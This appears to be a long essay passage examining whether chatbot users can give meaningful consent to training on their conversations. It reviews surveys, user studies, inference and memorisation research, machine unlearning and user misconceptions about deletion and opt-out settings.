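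Calo recommends no particular solution, and claims only that abandoning notice would be premature. That was reasonable in 2012, but no number of failed notices can refute it, because someone can always propose another kind. At some point, defenders of notice need to show that some kind works. Calo says the goal is to make people aware of what happens to their data, rather than to make them disclose less. By that standard, a notice succeeds if a user understands what will happen to their data and still chooses to share it.

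### How much users care about being asked

Better consent requests would matter less if users didn't care about being asked. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each user read 30 short scenarios in which somebody had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them.

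Software chose seven details of each scenario at random so that the researchers could separate their effects. The details were who received the conversations, where the recipient was based, for what purpose, which conversations were involved, whether anyone had asked or told the user, whether the conversations were anonymised, and whether identifying information had been removed first.

Only consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying information made a detectable difference to respondents' ratings. On average, they rated sharing with an insurance company about the same as sharing with a hospital, and personalised advertising about the same as research on the risks of AI. Scenarios in which users were told nothing scored about four points lower for appropriateness than those in which users were asked for consent in advance. Leaving in identifying information lowered the score by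 about two points, and failing to anonymise lowered it by about one. The paper's text and table are inconsistent on whether the two-point effect was statistically reliable, but both show that leaving the information in raised respondents' concern.

These effects are small. In the baseline scenario, the estimated score was only 41 out of 100 with all three safeguards in place, compared with about 34 without any of them. Most respondents seem to have disliked the sharing itself, and the safeguards made it slightly less objectionable.

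Respondents also gave almost the same rating to a scenario in which someone asked the user for consent and one in which someone only told her that her data had been collected. They evidently minded not being told. The result gives less support to the idea that they valued making the decision, since a person who is only informed has no decision to make.

Some respondents may have read too quickly to notice the difference. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made people spend at least five seconds on each scenario. The survey then took notably longer and participants liked it less, so the researchers dropped the rule. Without it, many people presumably spent less than five seconds on a paragraph with seven details. If the main sample read at the same speed, the true effects could be larger than the measured ones.

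Other answers in the survey support the claim that people want different things. When Tran and colleagues asked whether respondents would let their chat history improve product recommendations, the average was 47 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 33, so many were clearly willing and many were not. People also distinguished between kinds of data. Their average willingness to give a chatbot their chat history in return for more personalised replies was 63 out of 100, compared with 17 for their email. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month raised the figure for email only to 25.

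None of this shows that real users give informed consent. Each scenario stated in a few sentences who had received the conversations and for what purpose. Real users have to find this out for themselves, and surveys suggest that many don't. The scenarios also stated that someone had asked for consent, but not whether the user had understood the question or said yes, so respondents were rating the idea of being asked. Tran and colleagues doubt that users can easily give meaningful consent to systems this complex and opaque.

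### Warnings at the moment of typing

A company could warn people just before they send something sensitive. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface with a privacy panel beside the chat. When a user pressed "send", the panel checked the message for names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and US social security numbers. The user could replace each one with a label such as "[SSN]" or a fake value, choose a vaguer version of an address or date of birth, or send the message unchanged. The panel also had shortcuts to ChatGPT's memory switch and its opt-out from training.

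Ten computer science students used the chatbot for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. They worked first without the panel, then with it one to four days later. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about privacy.

Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none looked for the training or memory settings. With the panel, eight replaced at least some of the flagged details, and three of them replaced all of them. Four students began removing sensitive details themselves before sending their messages, and five changed at least one of the two settings.

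The students also relied heavily on the panel. The researchers had designed it to ignore health and financial details, and only one student looked for what it had missed, although four others noticed such details or suspected they were there. A panel like this would have flagged only Martin's name in Ruth's message.

The students' decisions about training show that the wording of a setting can affect what users do. Four opted out. Another said she would, but left training on after reading ChatGPT's description of the setting. One of the four who opted out then stopped anonymising his messages because he trusted OpenAI not to train on them. Opting out doesn't stop the company from storing messages, so he may have been less protected in some respects than if the setting hadn't existed.

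The students' main difficulties were extra work and worry about the answers. Some kept real details in because they thought the chatbot would need them, and one avoided fake names because he would have had to correct them all in the reply. Two students turned memory off, and both were unsure what this would do.

These observations of behaviour are more informative than the students' later comments that the panel had made them more mindful. But only ten students took part, they worked with invented documents, and all of them used the panel second. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the panel rather than from doing similar tasks again. The panel also recognised every instance of the six types of information because the researchers had planted them, whereas a real detector would miss some.

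Other researchers have built similar tools. Rescriber suggests redactions or vaguer wording before a user sends a message, CLEAR explains the possible risks and the relevant privacy policies, and Casper replaces identifying details automatically. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) write in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* that studies of these tools looked at short-term awareness and did not systematically test whether users' knowledge lasted. A user who clicks "redact" because a prompt appeared may not have learned anything about how her data is used.

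### Editing a conversation afterwards

Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, ran a stronger experiment with 188 people in the United States. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews, a subject that some people find embarrassing. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group submitted the conversation unedited. The second could edit it freely before submitting it. The third could do the same with help from a language model, which highlighted identifying details and offered a placeholder or a vaguer phrase for each.

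| | No editing (66 people) | Free editing (62) | Editing with AI suggestions (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details per message at the end | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change in identifying details after editing | – | 2.6% more | 41.2% fewer |
| People who removed some | – | 22.6% | 71.2% |
| Quality of answers (out of 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |
| Agreement that editing improved their sense of privacy control (out of 5) | – | 3.92 | 4.08 |

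The suggestions had a large effect on behaviour, but answers were about the same length in all three groups, and the differences in quality were not statistically significant. People who could edit freely mostly corrected typing errors or added to their answers, and so disclosed slightly more.

But the two editing groups reported almost the same sense of control. If Li and colleagues had relied on self-reports, they would have concluded that both tools worked equally well. A company that defends its privacy settings by showing that users feel in control relies on the same weak kind of evidence.

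Even the better tool left most of the identifying details in place. The quarter of participants who had disclosed the most details removed 36% of them on average, compared with 62% for the quarter who had disclosed the fewest. The chatbot had also received everything before participants began editing. In a consumer product, a tool like this could limit what the company trains on or shows to reviewers, but it couldn't keep the details from the company.

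At the end, Li and colleagues asked everyone in the two editing groups for separate permission to also keep the unedited conversations. All of them agreed, though they would have received full payment even if they had refused. Someone who had just replaced her employer's name with a placeholder therefore let the researchers keep the version that named it. She may have trusted a university team that had promised confidentiality, which would be the kind of sensible distinction users are supposed to be able to make. She may also have agreed simply because the researchers asked.

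### Per-conversation controls and opt-in defaults

That last request was opt-in, and it shows that people don't always refuse when asked to opt in. But it is poor evidence about commercial chatbots, because the participants were paid volunteers dealing with academics. Anthropic, which switched from opt-in to opt-out in 2025, could offer better evidence by comparing how many people allowed training under each arrangement, and whether those who did knew that they had.

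Controls for each conversation would suit someone whose preferences depend on the subject. Ruth might let a company train on her chats about recipes but not on those about her headaches. Temporary chats already offer a rough version of this, but they usually switch off memory and saved history along with training. A more precise control would ask her to decide every time she started a chat, and people pay less attention to such requests the more of them they get.

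Global Privacy Control, a browser setting or extension, can spare users those decisions by signalling to every website that they opt out. ICLE considers it effective because California law recognises the signal. Kyi and colleagues object that Chrome and Safari don't offer it, and that users can't vary their choice by site or type of data. The signal would also do little to limit training, because California's opt-out right probably doesn't cover it.

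### Asking a panel of users

Kyi and colleagues propose that users should decide together, through a consent assembly. This would be a randomly chosen group with a similar make-up to the people affected, like the citizens Ireland convened to discuss abortion and same-sex marriage. Its members would hear from different interested parties about a proposed use of data, discuss it, and decide whether to consent on everyone's behalf and on what conditions. Kyi and colleagues work through two cases, one of which is training generative AI.

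An assembly could make consent much better informed than a pop-up can, because a small group with time and expert help can learn how training works. It could also consider people who never use the chatbot but appear in other people's conversations, such as Ruth's brother. And it could rule on chats that a company collected years ago, where contacting every user would be impractical.

But if the assembly approved training and Ruth's neighbour disagreed, the neighbour would not have consented, because she never authorised the assembly to waive her claims. People's preferences vary, which is a main reason for leaving the choice with users, and also a reason to let her refuse individually even after the assembly has approved. Without that right, an assembly may be a good democratic way of making rules for companies, but it has to be defended as regulation rather than as consent.

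Kyi and colleagues present the idea as speculative design, a method of imagining possible futures in detail, and leave trials to later research. They cite an experiment as evidence that people can settle such questions together. Participants negotiated their privacy preferences and agreed in 97.5% of scenarios, in just over three minutes. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an assembly could understand a technical proposal when much of the information came from the company seeking the assembly's approval.

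### What would vindicate this view

A convincing test would run for months in a working chatbot, with ordinary users having their own conversations. The company would randomly choose some users to receive a better request. For example, it might show them what a reviewer would see, then ask to use the conversation for training. The others would keep the existing notices and settings. Nobody would lose features by refusing.

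Researchers would then need to measure more than how many people clicked "yes" or removed a name. Some weeks later, they could ask users who might read their conversations and what the company could do with them. They could also compare each person's choice with the preference she had stated separately, and reverse the default for half the users to see whether the same kinds of people still agreed and refused.

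The number of people who agreed wouldn't show whether their consent was meaningful. Most users might understand the request and still let the company train on their chats, which would be a success by Calo's standard. The case for leaving the choice with users would be proved right if some agreed and others refused, both groups could explain what they had decided, and similar people gave the same answers whichever default the company set.

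## The case that consent fails however well it is asked for

Suppose a chatbot company does everything defenders of consent could ask. It explains to Ruth in plain words how it would train on her conversations, doesn't do so unless she agrees, and takes nothing away if she refuses. She reads the explanation twice and agrees. Several scholars argue that her agreement still falls short of meaningful consent, because nobody can tell her everything she would need to know, and because her decision affects people the company never asked.

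### Too many decisions, too little to go on

The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the present system privacy self-management, in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of each use. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he objected that privacy harms are better assessed together than by each person one request at a time. Ruth's message about her headaches might be harmless in a training set, and her pharmacy's records and a data broker's file on her might be harmless too, but somebody who held all three could work out much more about her. Each company asks for her agreement separately, and none of them knows what the others hold.

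Careful reading would also take too long. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a 2008 estimate that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year. The average notice was about 2,500 words long at the time, and notices have since grown longer.

Even someone who read the notices carefully would not learn everything they needed to know. Before giving an organisation any data, Solove would want to talk to its chief privacy officer, question its engineers, read its contracts with other firms, and examine its algorithms and what they were trained on. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, describes such decisions as "a wild guess".

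People rely on things they can't inspect. Ruth doesn't examine the brakes before she gets into a taxi, and her agreement to the ride is still valid. But someone else has tested the brakes, and the taxi firm may have to pay if they fail. With a chatbot, she relies mostly on the company's description of its own conduct.

### What a short notice leaves out

In 2011 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described what she called the transparency paradox. A notice simple enough to read leaves out details that determine what happens to people's data, and including them would confuse even sophisticated readers. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) conclude in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that no notice can be both simple and faithful. Hartzog (2019) told a US Senate committee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that the problem would remain even if every technology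 company merged into one and people had only one policy to read.

A user can read "We use your conversations to improve our models" in three seconds. The sentence doesn't mention human review, how long the company keeps reviewed chats or that, at some companies, giving a reply a thumbs-up allows the chat to be used even if the user has opted out. The company could add all of this, but it would then need to explain what reviewers do and how well it filters out personal details.

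Patients can give informed consent to surgery even though the surgeon leaves out most of the details. The surgeon knows from thousands of earlier operations which complications are common and which are serious, so a short account can cover what matters. Nobody has comparable figures on the harm caused by how companies use chatbot conversations. Solove points out that a company can meet Europe's minimum requirements for informing people without telling them how likely the use is to harm them, which is what they most need to know. If researchers learned more about that risk, a short notice could tell people more.

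### What a conversation gives away

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that generative AI undermines consent in three ways, which they call the scope problem, the temporality problem and the autonomy trap. The scope problem is that people can agree to an initial use of their data but can't foresee everything that use will make possible. Their example is an actor who records her voice for audiobooks. A model trained on the recordings could imitate her voice to endorse a politician or give financial advice.

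This example is less troubling for text, because a model trained on billions of messages is unlikely to produce a recognisable imitation of Ruth. She is less able to foresee inference, where someone uses her data to work out facts about her that she never stated.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) measured how much a model could infer from real conversations. They paid people on a crowdworking site to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and answer questions about themselves. Their main analysis covered 1,057 people: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan.

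The researchers first used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, to look for personal information in all 1.24 million donated messages. It found some in 34.5%. A quarter of these concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, and 12% mood or personality. Only 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender. The median user first revealed something personal 14% of the way into their history. The researchers told the model to assume that people were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise, so some of these messages may have been about someone else.

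Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which the model had found users identifying themselves, for instance as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. They used the same model to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, so the guesses couldn't draw on any knowledge that the filter lacked. They scored the guesses using weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model puts people in the wrong group or misses people who belong in one.

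| What the model guessed | Always choosing the commonest answer | A simpler statistical model | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama did much better than the alternatives on country and gender, but barely better than the simpler model on age. For at least half of the people whose country or gender it settled on correctly, the first 5% of their messages was enough, while for age the median share needed was 70%.

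The country score would probably be lower if the text had been thoroughly redacted. Zaman and Garimella describe the text as stripped of names and places, but their description of the method says they used the name-finding software only to study disclosures, not to remove anything from the histories. Some histories may therefore still have contained the name of the user's city or employer. Writing in Portuguese also revealed which users were Brazilian.

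The model's mistakes followed a pattern. It identified 89% of the men correctly but only half of the women, and took 165 of the 360 women for men. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It recognised 95% of the Indian users but only 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis. It often placed those it got wrong in the United States or Britain, which made up 113 of its 124 guesses outside the four countries in one run.

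Zaman and Garimella also read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. For example, it underestimated the ages of people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software. A model's explanation may not show how it reached an answer, but these stereotypes closely match the errors.

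For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers could compare ChatGPT conversations with Google searches and YouTube histories. The conversations best predicted age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, income and religion. Even from conversations, the score for voting preference was only 0.52. A company with both chats and searches could combine them.

The participants were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries, and the researchers didn't test a real advertising system or try to identify anyone by name. But Llama-3.3 is far from the best model available now, and a company that runs a chatbot also holds the messages that the filter removed.

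If the company's request told Ruth that it would remove identifying details before training, the statement could be true and she could understand it perfectly, but she still wouldn't know what someone could work out from two years of her questions. Rereading them wouldn't help much, because the clues are spread across thousands of messages and mean little one at a time. Calo's argument supports showing her a preview of her message as a reviewer would see it, but that wouldn't show her this either. It would be better to show her the profile the company had already drawn up, but the company couldn't show her the profile a later model might produce.

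She would also be agreeing to mistakes. If she mostly asked about spreadsheets and Linux, a model might treat her as a man and choose what to show her on that basis. She can decide whether to reveal a fact about herself, but it is hard to see how she could give informed consent to a false inference the model has not yet made.

### People who never agreed

Inference also affects people who refuse. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people who disclose something about themselves can expose many others who share their more visible traits. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to identify its pregnant customers. Its analysts looked for distinctive patterns in the purchases of women who had signed up for its baby shower registry, then searched for the same patterns in other customers' records.

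A made-up example shows how this could work with a chatbot. A company has 100,000 users, and 2,000 of them agree to answer a survey about their mental health and let the company compare their answers with its usage logs. Of these, 200 are depressed. The company finds that 60 of the depressed users and 90 of the other 1,800 often use the chatbot between 2 and 5 a.m. So 40% of the 150 night-time users are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone who answered.

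The other 98,000 users told the company nothing about their mental health, but it still has their logs. If they resemble those who answered, 7,350 of them often use the chatbot at night, and 2,940 of those are depressed. The company now has a list of people who are four times as likely as average to be depressed, and none of them agreed to be on it. The other 4,410 people on the list are not depressed, but it might still be useful to an advertiser selling sleeping tablets.

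Ruth could have refused the survey, but the other 1,999 answers would have served the company almost as well. Her refusal would matter more if the people who agreed were unusual, because the pattern in their answers might then not hold for her. A rule against using the logs in this way would protect her whatever other people chose.

Users also reveal other people's secrets directly. Ruth told the chatbot about her brother's tumour. Another user might ask how to help a husband whose drinking he has hidden from everyone else, and a nurse might paste in a patient's notes to get a summary. The patient agreed to be treated and perhaps to the hospital's record-keeping, but a training setting on the nurse's account would also apply to the notes. Even a nurse who understood that setting perfectly would be making a choice that belongs to the patient.

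European law recognises the problem but does not solve it. The GDPR exempts Ruth when she writes about her family for purely personal reasons, but not the company. In principle, a company that gets someone's data from another person must tell the person concerned. It can avoid this duty where telling them would take disproportionate effort, and a chatbot company would have to identify Ruth's brother before it could contact him, which would intrude on him more than leaving him unidentified.

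Asking everyone is more practical when the people concerned are already in the conversation. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) considers AI assistants in messaging apps that use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipients read a message. If one member of a group asks an assistant to summarise the chat, the others' messages may go to the assistant too. The paper recommends that these features generally stay off until users opt in, and lists group consent among the issues that an app's designers must settle. Five friends in a group chat could vote on whether to use the assistant, but Ruth's brother has no such vote because he isn't part of her chats.

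He should not have a veto over everything Ruth says about him. His tumour is part of her family history, and she has good reason to mention it when she asks about her own headaches. But the company can answer her without training on what she said about him or showing it to a contractor. His interests give the company a reason to limit those uses even if she has agreed to them.

Hartzog gives the example of genetic testing. When members of his family send their DNA to a company, they also reveal some of his, and the company does not need his consent.

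### What withdrawal can't undo

Pistilli and Trevelin's temporality problem is that people consent at one moment, but the effects of their consent continue indefinitely. Ruth can withdraw her consent by deleting the chat and switching training off, but neither step changes a model that the company has already trained on her message.

During training, software compares the model's predictions with the training text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Ruth's message might slightly change a great many of them. No single parameter holds the message, so nobody can find it and remove it. Subtracting those changes afterwards wouldn't work either, because the software calculated every later adjustment from a model that her message had already altered.

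The effect of one message is usually too small to notice, but a model can sometimes reproduce part of its training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation. In 2021 a team led by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. The model had memorised some passages that appeared in only one document. Later experiments showed that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times. The research Christakis cites shows that the problem has persisted in commercial models.

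These experiments show that a private message could resurface, but Ruth can't tell from them how likely hers is to. Companies can lower the risk by removing duplicates before training. They can also block answers that match the training data, but the text stays in the model and someone may find a way around the block.

The most reliable way to remove a message's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, but this is far too expensive to do for every request. Machine unlearning is a set of cheaper methods. In one that Pistilli and Trevelin describe, called SISA, developers divide the training data into separate portions, train one model on each, and combine the models' answers. With 50 equal portions, deleting Ruth's message means retraining only one model, on about a fiftieth of the data, because the other 49 weren't trained on her message. Developers also save copies of the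 model during training, so they can restart from the last copy made before her message was added.

SISA removes the message's influence properly, but developers have to plan for it before they start training. It also trains each of the smaller models on only part of the data, while chatbot developers generally want one large model trained on all of it. Other methods adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the message. These methods need less computation, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. A tester can show that the model no longer repeats the message in response to certain prompts, but a different prompt might still make the model repeat it.

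None of these methods can retract answers the model has already given. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that those answers may become training data for other models.

In 2024 the French data protection authority recommended that developers who still have their training data retrain their models periodically to honour deletion requests, unless this would be disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that such retraining would be practical, given the money and energy it would take. But companies replace their models often anyway. If a company leaves Ruth's message out of the next model's training data, and doesn't train that model on the old one's answers, the message's influence ends when the old model goes out of use.

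Irreversibility doesn't make consent invalid either, just as it doesn't in surgery, as long as people know about it when they agree. A company that tells users they can "turn off training at any time" should add that this won't affect models it has already trained.

The third problem, the autonomy trap, is that a free choice can reduce a person's freedom later. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of people who agree to share their financial histories, which lenders' software then uses to decide who gets credit. A chatbot user might similarly agree to personalised advertising and later see offers that exploit a worry she confided.

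This is the weakest of the three arguments against consent. People often bind themselves by choice, for example by taking out a mortgage, and nobody thinks the later loss of freedom shows they didn't consent. But a mortgage borrower knows from the start what they will owe and for how long. Ruth would have had no such warning if a chat about overspending affected her chances of renting a flat six years later. The real objection is therefore that she couldn't foresee the use, which is the scope problem again.

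### When people can agree to an uncertain future

Richards and Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, distinguish three ways digital consent can be defective. Consent is unwitting if people don't know what they are agreeing to, coerced if they have no real choice, and incapacitated if they are unable to give valid consent, as with young children. They don't want to abolish consent, but think it works best when people are rarely asked to choose, can easily imagine the possible harms, and have good reason to take the choice seriously.

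Surgery usually meets all three conditions. Most people have few operations, they can easily picture one going wrong, and the danger makes them think carefully before agreeing.

The careful company's request to Ruth does less well. It asks her only once, but her answer covers every later conversation, including some about troubles she doesn't have yet. Asking before each chat would avoid this but fail the first condition. She can't easily imagine the harm from training, and nothing about tapping "yes" makes her stop and think. She is a capable adult and free to refuse, so her consent is neither incapacitated nor coerced, but it is still partly unwitting.

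Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, reply that the law should require better consent before giving up on consent altogether. They propose a standard of "demonstrably informed consent", under which a company would have to produce reliable evidence that a person understood. This would rule out most of what companies now treat as agreement. It would also take users more time, so companies would have to ask for less. But even if Ruth passed a test on everything the company knows today, she still wouldn't know what a later model will infer, and her passing wouldn't protect her brother.

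People do consent to unknown future uses of their samples and data in medical research. Biobanks store blood, tissue and health records, and many ask donors for broad consent, which covers studies that nobody has designed yet. The preamble to the GDPR allows for this by letting people consent to certain areas of scientific research, as long as the research keeps to recognised ethical standards.

Barocas and Nissenbaum explain why a signature can be enough in medicine. Before researchers recruit anyone for a risky study, they must persuade expert colleagues and an ethics board that its likely value justifies the risks. Patients know there are limits to what anyone may ask of them. In data protection, by contrast, almost any practice becomes permissible once people consent or the company anonymizes the data.

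Ethics review is the most important safeguard in a biobank because it makes up for what the donor couldn't know. A committee in 2040 can examine the actual study and refuse it, and it can consider the donor's relatives, who share some of her genes and never consented. A well-run biobank also limits the samples to health research, forbids researchers from trying to identify donors, and treats patients the same whether or not they donate. If a donor withdraws, it stops using her samples in new studies, though it can't undo the old ones.

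The people who gave Zaman and Garimella their ChatGPT histories had several of these protections. The researchers told them the project was about what AI systems can infer from such data, a university ethics board had approved it, and only the research team could see the histories. The donors couldn't know what the model would infer about them, since finding out was the purpose of the study. Even so, their consent was much closer to meaningful than that of someone who leaves a training setting on.

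So uncertainty alone doesn't defeat consent, and a chatbot company could ask for broad consent to training on similar terms. It would have to limit the purposes in advance and let an outside body review each new use, with the power to reject it. The consent assembly that Kyi and colleagues propose might serve as that body if it could refuse uses that users had already accepted. At present, companies that train on consumer chats mostly decide for themselves what counts as improving their services, and they profit from that decision. A committee that approved uses for their public benefit could justify research on diagnosing headaches more easily than advertisements for painkillers.

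Solove reaches a similar position for different reasons: banning every use to which people can't properly consent would ban nearly everything, and some people want to trade their data for a discount or a free service. He calls this the consent dilemma. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) find a wider version of it across American law, which has come to rely more on consent as doubts about consent have grown.

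Solove proposes that the law treat most agreement to data use as "murky consent", which is doubtful and so authorises only a weak and restricted licence. A company would have to ask properly, respect users' reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risks, and a regulator could hold the consent invalid if it didn't. The company would still need Ruth's consent to train on her message. But that consent would be no defence if the company used what she had said about her brother's tumour to sell her life insurance.

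## What users know about how their chats are used

Ruth read the careful company's explanation twice before she agreed. Most people agree without opening the document that describes what will happen to their data, and many never learn its contents another way. Researchers began measuring this for websites in the 2000s and have recently done the same for chatbots. Their results show how often real users' consent is informed, which is the first condition of meaningful consent.

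### The cost of reading

McDonald and Cranor's 2008 paper *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* estimated how long it would take someone to read the policy of every website they visited. Policies on 75 of the most popular American sites averaged about 2,500 words. According to Out-Law News, they assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is typical of people who have finished secondary school, so an average policy takes ten minutes. They estimated that an average American visits 1,462 sites a year, according to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*. Reading all of those sites' policies would take 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year and 40 minutes a day. Solove cites a different figure from the same paper, 201 hours.

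The shortest policy had 144 words, which takes about 35 seconds to read, and one popular site's had 7,669, which takes half an hour.

Ten minutes is probably too low an estimate of the time needed to understand an average policy. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, by McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, points out that most policies require a college reading level. The estimate assumes the reading speed of someone with a secondary education, and it leaves out the time needed to compare companies.

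In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. 74% took the "quick join" option, which let them accept the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone then saw the terms of service. People spent an average of 51 seconds on them, long enough to read about 210 words at the speed above, and 93% agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed these clauses.

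Older adults behaved similarly in a later experiment. York University's *service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) reports that 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another body part.

No court would enforce the clauses about children and kidneys, so people lost nothing by missing them. People might also read more carefully before telling a real company about their health. The clause about employers is better evidence, because a real network could act on it.

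Skipping the documents would matter less if people learned the facts elsewhere. In 2023 a team led by the communication scholar Joseph Turow gave about 2,000 American adults 17 true-or-false statements about what companies do, and are allowed to do, with people's data. Some 77% got nine or fewer right, while guessing every answer would get eight or nine right on average.

### Surveys of chatbot users

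The best evidence on chatbots comes from Britain. In June and July 2024, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) screened a sample of 3,270 UK adults that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. It analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week.

Only 35.8% of respondents said that the chatbot's parent company uses people's inputs to build a new version that gives better responses, while 10.5% said it doesn't and 53.8% didn't know. When asked whether users can opt out of this, 14.1% said yes, 9.4% said no and 76.5% didn't know.

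Some of those who said yes may have been guessing. Some who said no may have been right, because two-thirds of the sample used chatbots at work and companies typically leave business accounts out of training. But even if every "no" was correct, fewer than half of these regular users knew whether the company was training on what they typed.

A smaller survey seems to contradict this. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly, and three-quarters had heard of chats being used to train AI models.

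| | Grosse and Ebert (906 weekly users) | Malki and colleagues (211 monthly users) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies train on chats | 35.8% said their chatbot's company does | 75.8% had heard of the practice |
| Users can opt out | 14.1% said they can | 28.9% were aware of the option |
| Company staff may read chats | – | 39.8% had heard of the practice |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Education doesn't, since about 70% of each sample had a degree. Grosse and Ebert asked people about the company behind their own chatbot. Malki and colleagues first gave everyone a simple definition of model training, then described a company that trains on a user's chats and asked whether they had heard of this before. People can more easily recognise a practice when someone describes it than know whether their own provider does it. Consent requires knowing what their own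 provider does, because they are agreeing to what that company will do with their chats.

American users don't feel well informed either. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 of them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they rated "I feel well-informed" about chatbots' data practices 2.30 and a statement about reviewing chatbots' policies 2.38. The researchers recruited through social media and acquaintances, so their sample was young and highly educated, and they didn't test what participants knew.

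People also tend to overstate how much they read. Nearly a quarter of Malki and colleagues' participants said they had read their chatbot's privacy policy, but an earlier British study cited in the paper found that fewer than 1% of people clicked on such policies.

All three teams collected their answers before OpenAI put advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. A user who was fully informed in 2024 would have more to learn now.

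### Where the 76% figure comes from

Christakis reports that 76% of chatbot users in a UK study "lacked a basic understanding" of the privacy risks. A footnote in Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) credits the figure to *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), a study of 41 people. Most were students, staff and alumni whom the researchers reached through their own contacts, largely in computer science.

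The figure appears in the abstract, but it doesn't match the results of any question about knowledge. When Ive and colleagues listed three privacy risks and asked participants which ones they knew about, 95% ticked at least one and 71% at least two. When asked why sharing information with a chatbot could be risky, 93% gave at least one of the reasons the researchers were looking for.

The figure most likely comes from a question about behaviour. When asked what they did to protect their privacy while chatting, 32% of participants described nothing and 44% described only a little, a total of 76%. In the first version of the paper, Ive and colleagues wrote that 31 of the 41 participants took no more than one protective measure, which is also 76%. If so, the figure is the share of people who did little about the risks, and some of them may have understood the risks well and decided to accept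 them.

The abstract's other figure, 27%, has a similar problem. The abstract gives it as the share of people who didn't understand how chatbot companies handle data. In the results, it is the share who mentioned that chatbots store and use data, though most of them were vague about how.

So the 76% isn't a reliable estimate of what British users know. The participants' written answers are more useful. Ive and colleagues expected people who work closely with AI to know more than most, but only six of the 41 described a concrete way a privacy breach could hurt them, such as blackmail or unwanted advertising.

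### What people get wrong

A user who doesn't know whether deletion works might be careful about what she types, but one who wrongly believes it removes everything has less reason to be.

Malki and colleagues showed people a made-up settings page, modelled on real chatbots, and asked what each control would do. For the switch that turns off training, 54% correctly answered that the company would stop using their chats in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the switch would also remove what the model had learned from them. The remaining 10% thought the switch would do nothing.

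More people were wrong about deletion, with 88% expecting the company to permanently erase their chats within days if they deleted them all. Most of those expected it to happen at once. But OpenAI can take up to 30 days, and Google can keep a reviewed chat for up to three years. 43% also thought that deleting their chats would remove what the model had learned from them within days, while just under half said this would never happen. A few said it would take months or years, and they may have been right, since companies eventually replace their models.

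These mistakes are about the steps a worried user is most likely to take. The most common protective measure in the survey was deleting chats, which 31% of respondents had done. Someone who regrets telling a chatbot about an affair may delete the conversation and believe that it is no longer stored anywhere.

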